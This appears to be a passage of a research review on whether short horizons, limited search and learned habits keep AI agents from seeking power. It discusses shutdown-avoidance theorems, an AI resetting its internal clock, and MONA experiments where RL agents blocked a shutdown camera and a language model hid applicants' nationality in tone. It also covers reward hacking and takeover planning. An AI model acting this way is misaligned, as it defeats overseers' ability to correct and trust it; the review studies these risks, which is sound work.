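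An agent's patience affects which option is likely to be best. For example, an agent at a fork can go left into a dead end, or right along a corridor to a junction with 100 places where it could settle. Each state again has a random reward. If $\gamma$ is close to 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so left and right are equally likely to be best. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, it cares almost entirely about where it ends up, and the best of the 101 final places is on the right in 100 cases out of 101.

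Turner and colleagues proved two main kinds of result about what such agents tend to do. Agents "tend" to take an action, in their sense, if shuffling any assignment of rewards to states in every possible way gives at least as many versions that favour the action as favour the alternative. One kind of result holds for every discount factor but requires a strict symmetry, in which the futures that one action opens up include an exact copy of those that the other opens up. The fork doesn't qualify, because the corridor delays everything on the right.

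The other result covers many more environments, but only when $\gamma$ equals 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so a finite delay does not lower that average. In the gather-or-earn example, it would gather for a million steps to raise its income by 1%. The proof that agents tend to avoid shutdown applies to agents of this kind. It implies, for example, that for most ways of assigning rewards in Pac-Man, such an agent would avoid letting a ghost kill it immediately.

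Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents that still discount a little would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They prove that power changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so an action that gains power at $\gamma = 1$ also gains it just below 1, but they do not prove that the action is still the best choice there. The theorems therefore give much less reason to expect power-seeking from an impatient agent than from one with unlimited patience.

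Even a patient agent may pass up power if gaining it requires a detour. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an earlier version of these theorems, gives the example of a student choosing between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. The student could still attend college after trade school, so starting at trade school keeps all three careers open and gives more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the student's favourite, going straight to college is best two times out of three.

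### A faster agent needs less patience

Carlsmith points out that the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain power and put it to use. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 per day and would need 1,000 days to gather enough resources to triple its income. Gathering resources first would be worth about a ten-thousandth as much as starting to earn immediately. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, it needs only 100 days, and gathering first is worth 1.10 times as much as earning immediately. It may also earn ten times as fast, but that raises the value of both options equally. The AI now has a reason to seek power, even though its discount factor hasn't changed.

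This calculation assumes that the agent discounts by calendar time. If it discounts by its own steps, faster hardware makes no difference, and the agent would have to find a route to power that takes fewer steps. Developers who want to rely on a short horizon would need to know which measure of time the AI uses. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that an AI could interfere with this measure, for example by stopping and restarting its internal clock. It also warns that a period "short enough to be safe" may stop being safe as AI becomes able to do more in it.

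Speed also matters when an agent cares about several things at once. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but it would require a month away from home. They would clearly do better to stay with their family and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. If taking over the world required only an afternoon, their family would be a much weaker reason not to do it.

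### Training an agent one step at a time

Developers could try to give an AI a short horizon by setting the discount factor to 0 during training. In the learning rule for cached values, this would stop value from spreading back from the food to the lever, so a rat would never come to value pressing the lever. An AI with the same limitation could learn little that takes more than one step, unless someone directly rewarded its useful early steps.

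Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method based on this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where the sum is the discounted reward from all later steps. Under MONA, it maximises only

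$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later but doesn't wait to see the result. So the agent can learn to take steps towards a distant goal that only the overseer cares about.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step "reward hacking", in which an agent takes several steps to earn reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one of the three test environments, this involved something much like avoiding shutdown. An agent on a small grid had to push a box into a hole, and a camera ended the session as soon as it detected a box going in. Each box in the hole added 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracted 0.01. The agent could first block the camera's view with a box, which kept the session going and let it score twice.

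In the results that Farquhar and colleagues released, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked its reward 91.5% of the time, while the one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time (Heath 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*). Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps of future reward counted, and the agent became more likely to block the camera as the number grew. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found one at which it did so without hacking.

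The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught it to write very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

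In the remaining environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

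Both methods in these comparisons used the same feedback, but they differed in whether later rewards influenced what the agent learned about earlier actions. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that a short training horizon can remove the incentive to prepare a hack in advance. But the tasks were small, the language models took only two steps, and the researchers designed the environments to make hacking possible. None of the tasks tested whether an agent would seek power in the wider world.

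An agent trained with MONA earns less of the reward its designers measure, almost by definition, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. This did no harm where the extra reward came from cheating, but it would matter if the reward came from a brilliant idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, since an overseer would see no reason to approve it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues were developing the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for existing ones, which they thought posed limited risks.

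The protection also works only if approval is based on whether a step looks sensible in advance. In a version of the loan task, the researchers instead scored each rewritten application by giving it to a copy of the model that was no longer learning and measuring how good the copy's decision was. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. Even with such approval, the agent has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is, and MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers.

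Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with one that had to learn what to approve. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The result shows that a useful overseer is hard to build, but it is weak evidence about whether an imperfect one would be safe.

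In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models given text versions of standard safety tests often earned high rewards while doing badly on hidden safety goals, even before any training on the tests. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, and more precise feedback about which actions had earned the reward did not solve the problem. The paper didn't test MONA, but its results give another reason for caution, because shortening the horizon in later training might not remove shortcuts that a model already favours.

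### Whether short tasks can add up to a long one

One objection to relying on short horizons is that people want AI to do things that take years, such as running a company. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* adds that training an AI on tasks with many steps would probably make it care about later results, even if nobody intended this.

AIs with short horizons could still help with long projects, because a long project consists of short tasks. An AI could draft a company's five-year plan because it cares about producing a good draft today. Other systems could then carry out the plan one step at a time, while people decide what to do next. MONA provides some support for this, since its agents took useful early steps without any stake in the final result. In his report, Carlsmith accepts that this arrangement is possible, but expects competition to push companies to automate more of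 the process and leave people out of it.

The reply seems most convincing for work where an experienced person can recognise a good next step, such as most software development or the everyday running of a business. It is weaker where success depends on ideas that no overseer would recognise as good, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that invents a new branch of science. Some safety work suits short-sighted systems well. Carlsmith mentions searching code for backdoors and judging whether another AI's proposed action looks dangerous, neither of which requires the system to care about what happens next year.

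Dividing up the work doesn't guarantee that the whole arrangement is short-sighted. If the overseer approves of steps that increase a company's influence, agents that care only about approval will take those steps, and the company will gain power. The overseer could at least refuse to approve them, and the agents would then have no reason of their own to continue.

This assumes that an agent trained on short tasks will care only about the short term. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it may not. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and a model may already have a character with longer-term aims before short-horizon training begins. Some of those aims could come from the developers themselves. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that developers train AI to respect the law, follow ordinary ethics and avoid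 harming people, and that these concerns have no clear end date. An AI that wants to prevent harm today may also want to prevent it a hundred years from now.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests that developers state how long a training "episode" is, meaning the period over which results affect what the model learns, and then test whether the model's goals extend beyond it. They could also look for situations that tempt the model to give up reward now for something later, and train it not to. The report proposes studying this in models that don't yet understand they are in training, since a model that does understand might hide its longer-term goals.

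## How a limited search can miss a plan

An agent that stops to plan and cares about results many years away may still never think of its best plan. Any search that finishes in a reasonable time leaves nearly all possible plans unexamined. Whether this keeps the agent from seeking power depends on which plans the search leaves out.

### Why search is expensive

If an agent has $b$ options at each step, there are $b^d$ different plans of $d$ steps. With ten options per step, that makes a hundred plans of two steps, a million of six and a trillion of twelve. An agent with time to examine $N$ plans can compare everything it might do over the next

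$$d=\frac{\log N}{\log b}$$

steps. With ten options per step, ten times as much computation buys one more step. An agent that can examine a million plans looks six steps ahead, and a thousand times as much computation gets it only to nine.

Many problems branch faster than this. A chess player has about thirty possible moves and the opponent has about as many replies, so there are some 700 million possible sequences of three moves each. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that human experts probably search far fewer positions than AI systems do, and that their brains use much less energy.

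Checking one plan of a hundred steps takes only about a hundred predictions. Comparing it with other possible plans takes many more, so an agent can look far ahead if it ignores most of the alternatives. People do this in several ways, and each way misses different plans.

### Giving up on plans that contain a large loss

A limited search can miss a plan by "pruning" the tree of possible plans, which means dropping a branch without examining what lies further along it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this by having 46 volunteers in London move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves and finish with as much as possible, so they faced up to 256 sequences. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence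 before making any move.

Some moves brought a large loss, and the largest win, 140, sometimes came right after one. The large loss was 70 for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 140 for the third. The 140 group could avoid every large loss without earning less, because another sequence of moves always paid just as well. Avoiding large losses cost the 70 group the most. The volunteers tended to prune, meaning they stopped thinking a sequence through when they reached a large loss, even when this cost them money. If they had pruned only when it did no harm, the 70 group would have pruned least, but Huys and colleagues found no difference between the groups.

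A small calculation shows how this can hide a good plan. Suppose a path loses 70 and then wins 140, for a total of 70. If the agent stops thinking after the loss with probability $p$, and treats whatever it hasn't examined as worth nothing, it will value the path on average at

$$-70+(1-p)\times 140$$

This is negative when $p$ is above one half, so the agent would usually prefer to do nothing.

Huys and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices to test whether a dislike of losses, or a general reluctance to think far ahead, could explain them instead. People did treat losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but pruning was still needed to explain their choices. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The best model predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for one that examined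 every sequence to the end.

A plan for gaining power may begin with a costly investment, such as borrowing heavily to buy a company. An agent that prunes like these volunteers might reject the purchase before working out what it could do with the company. Unlike an agent that discounts the future, it would value the later benefits fully if it considered them.

However, the experiment only partly supports this. When a problem had three moves, people in the 70 group accepted an immediate loss to reach the win that followed. They tended to avoid the same loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. In problems of four or five moves, they found the best sequence more often if its large loss came in the first half. A limited search may therefore be more likely to miss a long plan that needs an investment in the middle than one that needs it at the start.

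Plans to gain power also don't always begin with a loss. An agent may spend a year studying or making contacts and earn nothing, but without losing anything either, and the experiment gives no reason to expect pruning in that case. Even a real loss may not put an agent off if it has learned to think of the loss and the later benefit together. Most people who consider going to university don't drop the idea when they think of the fees, because they know that graduates often earn more.

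### How many steps ahead people look

Most experiments on planning use small problems, which limit how far ahead anyone can usefully look. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2\times10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

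Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so the researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model gives a position a quick score by counting patterns of pieces, then repeatedly extends the most promising line of play. It drops branches with low scores, which shortens the search but can make it miss a winning sequence. It also sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model has found.

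Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength also rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth rose by nearly one move over 100 games. The increase in depth did not come from playing more slowly in either group.

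Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With 20 seconds instead of 5, they planned only about 0.6 of a move further ahead. They didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The model estimated that most people planned four to six moves ahead, but this is probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found shallower planning. The model plans its later moves only loosely, and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Van Opheusden and colleagues got lower estimates when they made the model stop searching sooner, but depth still increased with practice. The evidence that practice deepens planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of moves.

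Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this study in an old debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Both may matter, because the better players also remembered the important patterns better, which could have let them assess more positions in the same time. If so, how far ahead an agent can plan would depend on what it has practised. An agent with little experience of seizing power might still have a lot of experience in business and negotiation, which would help it plan much of what seizing power involves.

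Beginners seem to look far fewer steps ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to them. In one experiment, 238 people judged how likely each player was to win a game they had never played. The model that best matched their answers simulates about six complete games, looking only one step ahead at each turn and favouring moves that advance the player's own line or block the opponent's. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, compared with 65% for a model that looked about five steps ahead and examined about 500 times as many positions.

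These quick judgements were reasonably good. In the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62% of the variation in people's answers. A person can get an idea of how a game will end by imagining the whole game several times, without comparing many alternatives. An agent in an unfamiliar situation might likewise see roughly where a course of action leads but miss a plan that depends on an unusual move halfway through.

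### The few options that come to mind

In a board game the rules list every legal move, but people seldom get such a list elsewhere. Someone deciding what to have for dinner could choose among thousands of dishes but will seriously consider very few. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, propose that cached values bring to mind options that have generally been good in the past, and that the person then uses planning to choose among them.

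They tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that were moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner and then listed every food they had thought of. They tended to think of foods they usually liked, then pick one that they could eat. Of the foods they listed, 66% were ones they generally liked more than average, and 13% were ones they liked less. Only 49% were better than average for eating after dental surgery, and 33% were worse, but 85% of the foods they chose were better than average for that situation.

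Because these foods all came from people's own lives, Morris and colleagues also ran a more controlled version. Participants learned how many points each month of the year was worth. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more were slightly more likely to come to mind, but no more likely to be the final choice. The effect on what came to mind did not appear among people for whom every month had meant losing points.

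People typically reported considering two to four options, and more when they had longer to think. A simulation suggests why so few can be enough. An agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Examining an action took one unit and carrying one out took 25. If the agent examined every action, it had time to carry out only one. If it relied entirely on cached values, it could act 41 times, but without checking whether any of its choices suited the situation. The agent earned the most by considering between 2 and 12 actions, unless cached values predicted the current values perfectly.

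A shortlist based on past value works only if past values predict current ones. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, simulated agents that used past values to pick ten options out of 1,000 and examined only those. They did almost twice as well as agents that didn't plan when the correlation between past and current values was 0.75, but did badly when it was near zero. In an experiment with 205 people, past value had about 17% of the weight in determining which words came to mind, and for about half the people it had very little influence. Other cues also matter, such as whether an option seems to fit the current question.

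An agent that finds options this way could miss a plan for gaining power if nothing like it had worked before. Even if the agent examined its shortlist carefully and chose correctly, the best plan would not have been on the list.

### When missing a plan makes sense

These shortcuts may be a good use of limited resources, even when they look like defects in human reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that much of human thinking can be explained this way. They ask what a mind should do when thinking takes time and effort, and compare the answer with what people do. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses this idea to explain why psychologists are disappointed by people's errors while computer scientists are impressed by how many problems people solve. People have limited computation, so they must use it well and rely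 on shortcuts that sometimes fail.

*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the formal version. A shortcut, or heuristic, $h$ scores the value $U_h$ of the result it leads to, minus the cost $C_h$ of the thinking it takes. The best heuristic for a given environment has the highest expected score:

$$h^\star=\arg\max_{h}\;\mathbb{E}[U_h-C_h]$$

The comparison covers only heuristics that the brain in question can carry out. Suppose examining every restaurant in town would find a dinner worth 10 but take effort worth 6, while choosing among three familiar ones would find a dinner worth 8 and take effort worth 1. The full search scores 4 and the short one scores 7, so a sensible person would choose the short one and miss the best restaurant.

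The pruning experiment is awkward for this theory, because people kept pruning when it cost them money. A possible defence is that the habit of abandoning a line of thought when it reaches a large loss works well enough in everyday life, and that the brain can't easily switch it off for one laboratory task. But a researcher who is free to choose the environment and how much effort thinking takes could explain many mistakes this way. The defence would be more convincing with independent evidence that pruning is useful in everyday life.

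If an agent limits its search to save time and computation, that isn't evidence that it is reluctant to gain power. A resource-rational agent would search harder for a plan whenever it expected a large enough gain.

### When one proposal in a million involves seizing power

Suppose that an agent thinks of plans at random and that one in a million involves seizing power. If the proposals are independent, the chance that $k$ of them include at least one such plan is

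$$1-(1-0.000001)^k$$

| Number of proposals | Chance of at least one plan to seize power |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A limited search looks like strong protection in the first row and hardly any in the last. The protection depends on the total number of proposals, not the number per decision. An agent that considers four options per decision will reach a million proposals after 250,000 decisions, which takes 25 days at 10,000 decisions a day. These figures are not the chance that the agent will seize power, because it must also judge the plan better than its alternatives and be able to carry it out.

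Thinking of another proposal also has a cost. If one proposal in a million would gain the agent $G$, each further proposal is worth $G/1{,}000{,}000$ on average. A person who needs a minute per proposal, and whose time is worth 30 cents a minute, should keep looking only if the plan would gain them more than \$300,000. For a machine that spends a tenth of a cent per proposal, the threshold is \$1,000. Both would first need some reason to think that such a plan exists.

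The chance of finding a plan depends heavily on whether proposals are independent. Suppose that half of all agents never think of seizing power, however long they search, while the other half think of it twice in every million proposals. The average is still one in a million, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent thinks of it within ten million proposals is about 50%, compared with 99.995% if proposals were independent. An agent that keeps returning to the same few ideas may gain little from a longer search.

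### Why plans for power may be easy to find

Real proposals are not random either, and this makes the protection much weaker for some kinds of power. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. They call this a bias towards "general practical utility".

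The theory of instrumental convergence concerns actions that are useful for many different goals, such as getting money and allies. A mind that proposes whatever has been useful in many situations should propose these actions quite often. An agent could also learn the familiar advice to get money and allies first from any library, without discovering it through search. If one proposal in ten is of this kind, an agent that considers just four independent options will think of it 34% of the time. The shortcuts that make planning feasible could therefore lead an agent towards power.

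The bias towards likely actions has the opposite effect on extreme plans, making a search less likely to find them. A person who needs money will probably think of working longer hours before thinking of robbing a bank. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* reports three studies which suggest that adults often treat immoral actions as impossible by default, though they can reach a different answer when they reason explicitly about what is possible. This default may keep many harmful plans from coming to mind. An AI would have the same protection only if its training gave it a similar default, and the protection might weaken when it reasoned carefully.

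A limited search is therefore more likely to miss a detailed plan for taking over a government than to miss ordinary ways of gaining wealth and influence. But an agent doesn't need the detailed plan at the start. It can seek money because money is generally useful, and look for better uses of it later.

Plans for power also have far fewer steps when each step is abstract. Founding a company and then buying a newspaper may involve thousands of actions, and no agent could search through every possible sequence. But the plan has only three steps when it is described as "found a company, make it profitable, buy a newspaper". If each step has ten options, there are only 1,000 such plans to search.

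People plan in large steps even in simple puzzles. In the phone game described in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, a player traces a path through a grid to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where the player must think up to eight gems ahead. The study measures planning depth in gems instead of moves, since the route to each gem can cross several points on the grid. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) studies plans with several levels of detail and scores planning strategies by the reward they bring minus a penalty for computation.

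If Byrnes is right that the brain has no built-in procedure for searching the future one small step at a time, a brain-like agent can assess a thought such as "I'll start a company" as a whole. A plan for power that takes an enormous number of small steps would then not necessarily be hard for the agent to think of.

Anyone can think of an abstract, one-step plan such as "become president", but almost nobody can carry it out. An agent with such a plan still has to fill in the details, and limited search may make it fail there or choose a poor route. Limited search therefore reduces the agent's chance of success more than its tendency to try, unless it can tell in advance that it would fail.

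### Plans the agent would have rejected anyway

An agent that never considers seizing power may be restrained by its limited search, or it may be one that wouldn't try however long it thought. Carlsmith gives an example of each in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Limited search restrains a sociopath who never thinks of robbing a neighbour. A person fetching coffee would not try to take over the world even after a thousand years of thought, as long as their motives and circumstances stayed the same.

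Carlsmith adds that an agent may never think of a plan because the plan is bad, and so not worth the effort of thinking about. This fits the finding that people mostly think of options that have generally been good. So whatever would make an agent hate and reject a plan might also keep the plan off its shortlist.

The pruning experiment contains something like both cases. Volunteers in the 140 group ignored paths beyond a large loss, but they would have gained nothing by examining them because an equally good path was always available. Volunteers in the 70 group ignored paths that would have earned them more money. Both groups pruned in the same way, and only a comparison with the best available path shows that pruning changed the result for the 70 group but not for the 140 group.

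An observer could test an AI the same way, by suggesting the missing plan to it, preferably in a simulation, and seeing whether it accepts. If it refuses for reasons that would also apply outside the simulation, its good behaviour doesn't depend on failing to find the plan. If it accepts, its safety has depended on not having the idea, and it could lose that protection by learning of the plan from a person, a book or another AI.

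Carlsmith thinks that a planner more capable than people would by default consider plans for takeover, since it would understand how to gain power and what power could do for it. He also raises the possibility of deliberately filtering the plans an AI considers. In the sampling example, a filter that removed 99% of plans to seize power would cut their frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred million. The agent would then need about 100 million proposals, instead of one million, for a 63% chance of finding such a plan. The filter would help less than this if it kept missing the same kind of plan, such as one that looked like an ordinary business investment.

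## How an agent can gather power without planning to

Habit, a short horizon and a limited search can each stop an agent from working out how power would help it. They prevent power-seeking only if the agent has to work this out first. An agent might gain power without planning to, by collecting money because reward has often followed money, or by keeping its options open because that is its usual rule.

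### How money gains a value of its own

Suppose an agent's world has three states: working, having money and eating. Work leads to money, money leads to a meal, and only the meal brings a reward, worth 1. The agent never plans. It stores a cached value $V$ for each of the first two states and corrects it after every step, as the rat did for the lever and the food tray:

$$V(\text{money})\leftarrow V(\text{money})+\alpha\,[1-V(\text{money})]$$

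$$V(\text{work})\leftarrow V(\text{work})+\alpha\,[\gamma V(\text{money})-V(\text{work})]$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the values change like this:

| Meals eaten so far | Value of having money | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Work, like the rat's lever, gains no value from the first reward. After that, the agent treats getting money as a success in itself, so work gains value from it. After ten meals, the agent will choose work over anything worth less than 0.89, without considering what the money is for.

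The same process works over distances that no search could cover. If the reward comes after 100 steps with ten options at each, a planner would have $10^{100}$ plans to compare, while an agent with cached values compares only its ten next steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the reward 100 steps away eventually brings the starting point's value to $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37.

Without foresight, the agent has to rely on experience. Value moves back one step per run, so the agent must complete the sequence at least 100 times before the starting point gains any value, and it needs luck, a teacher or someone to imitate to complete it at all. Cached values can make up for limited search but not for a short horizon. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the starting point would be worth only 0.00003.

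Money also leads to many rewards besides meals. A resource that comes before many different rewards gains value from all of them, so an agent with varied tasks has many chances to learn to value it. The result resembles instrumental convergence, but the agent reaches it by learning instead of reasoning. Carlsmith's list of requirements for planned power-seeking leaves out agents of this kind.

As in the devaluation test, the agent would keep working after money had stopped being useful. If every restaurant closed after the tenth meal, it would go back to work, and the value of working would rise slightly, to 0.895, because money would still have its old value when the agent earned it. Money would lose half its value only after the agent failed to buy a meal, and working would start to lose value the next time the agent went to work. Such an agent might gather far more than it could use.

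Thorstad describes similar behavior in experiments. One agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, but in new surroundings it cut them down so fast that it caused deforestation.

Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such mistakes, because broader training leaves less room for them. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and its answer described this as inefficient. That is reasonable evidence that the model understands the mistake, but weaker evidence that it would avoid it, since people can explain that money matters only for what it buys and still hoard it.

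An agent can also combine cached values with a short search. A search that stops early needs some way to score the situations where it stops. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed an approximate formula for scoring chess positions, since no computer could follow every game to its end. A brain-like agent could use cached values as its scores. It would then need to look only one step ahead to see that an action brings in money, and the cached value of money would already reflect what usually comes later.

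### Rules that keep options open

Chess programs often score a position partly by "mobility", the number of legal moves a player has. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility*, Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, examined 350 tournament games in which neither player was ahead in pieces after the 20th move, and found a definite correlation between a player's mobility and the number of games won. This may be because stronger players get more mobile positions as well as more wins, but a program can count its moves without any model of why they help.

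Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, generalise this idea to agents of any kind. They observe that animals strive for dominance and people for money and power, and that these all let their owner do many different things later. Someone who doesn't know what to do, they suggest, can follow a rule of thumb and choose whatever leads to more status, money and control. Their measure, "empowerment", is how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later perceive:

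$$E=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

$A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the agent's sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much the sensor reading reveals about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the highest value of $I$ that any way of choosing the actions could give. If each sequence has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

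An agent that can stay still or move one square at a time on an empty grid can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. Its empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits near a box it can't move, because the box blocks some routes. It rises to as much as 7.79 bits near a box it can push, because the agent can choose among about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. But if the agent can't perceive the box, being able to push it doesn't increase its empowerment.

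Empowerment also depends on how reliably an agent's actions work. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), it is low on slippery ice because the agent can't control where it ends up. If an agent has two actions and each has the intended result 90% of the time and the other result 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If both results are equally likely whatever the agent does, its empowerment is zero. It is also zero once a predator has eaten the agent, because all its actions then have the same effect. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid death without having self-preservation as a goal.

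Calculating empowerment exactly requires as much lookahead as planning does. An agent with five possible actions would have to consider 3,125 sequences to find its five-step empowerment, the same number as in a full search to that depth. But it would not need a goal, and it could use approximations that take little computation, such as counting its legal moves or its money. Klyubin and colleagues add that a designer could use empowerment to select agents in simulated evolution. The agents would then act as though they maximised empowerment, even though they knew nothing about it.

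### Why a short-sighted agent needs such rules more

A planner that could see every outcome would not need to keep options open for their own sake. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one place where it could settle, and the right path leads to a junction with three, all equally far away. Each place is worth a random amount between 0 and 1.

| What the agent can see at the fork | How often it goes right | What it gets on average |
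|---|---|---|
| What all four places are worth | 75% | 0.80 |
| Only how many places each path leads to | 100% | 0.75 |
| Nothing, so it tosses a coin | 50% | 0.625 |

All three agents can compare the places at the junction once they reach it. The agent that sees everything goes left one time in four, when the best place is on the left, while the agent that can only count always goes right. In this example, limited foresight makes the agent more likely to choose the path with more options, and following the rule recovers most of what it loses by not seeing the outcomes.

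The example involves planning depth, not time horizon. An impatient agent would be unlikely to learn a rule for keeping options open if the rewards arrived much later. But a designer or evolution could build the rule in, and the agent's discount factor would make no difference while it followed it.

People seem to estimate which choices will open up others. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed how 29,493 people played *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and try to make new things by combining two at a time. There are 720 things to make, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Clay and life make a human, which can lead to 83 other things, while space and life make an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

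Brändle and colleagues counted an element as more empowering if it could lead to more new things. Players did not have a list of combinations, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate which ones would seem promising. They trained the networks on word meanings and part of the game's list. In a statistical model of players' choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a tendency to try elements they had seldom used. Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element, whereas success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

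Some of this preference came from choosing combinations that looked likely to work. To control for that, the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. Empowerment still mattered, but its weight was only 0.08.

Paid participants also played two smaller versions of the game, which shared the same hidden structure. In one, 97 people saw familiar names and pictures, while in the other, 98 people saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The first group preferred empowering elements and made 89 elements on average. The second showed no such preference and made 28 on average. A rule for keeping options open is therefore useful only to an agent that can recognise which things lead to more options, and people in this game did so from general knowledge.

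The game is much weaker evidence that people want options for their own sake. The goal is to make new things, so an element that leads to 83 others directly serves it. The game does show that people can pursue possibilities without a particular result in mind.

### Power-seeking without optimal choice

The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume an agent that always makes the best possible choice. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that a much weaker condition, which they call retargetability, is enough. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

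They explain this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and dying is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two.

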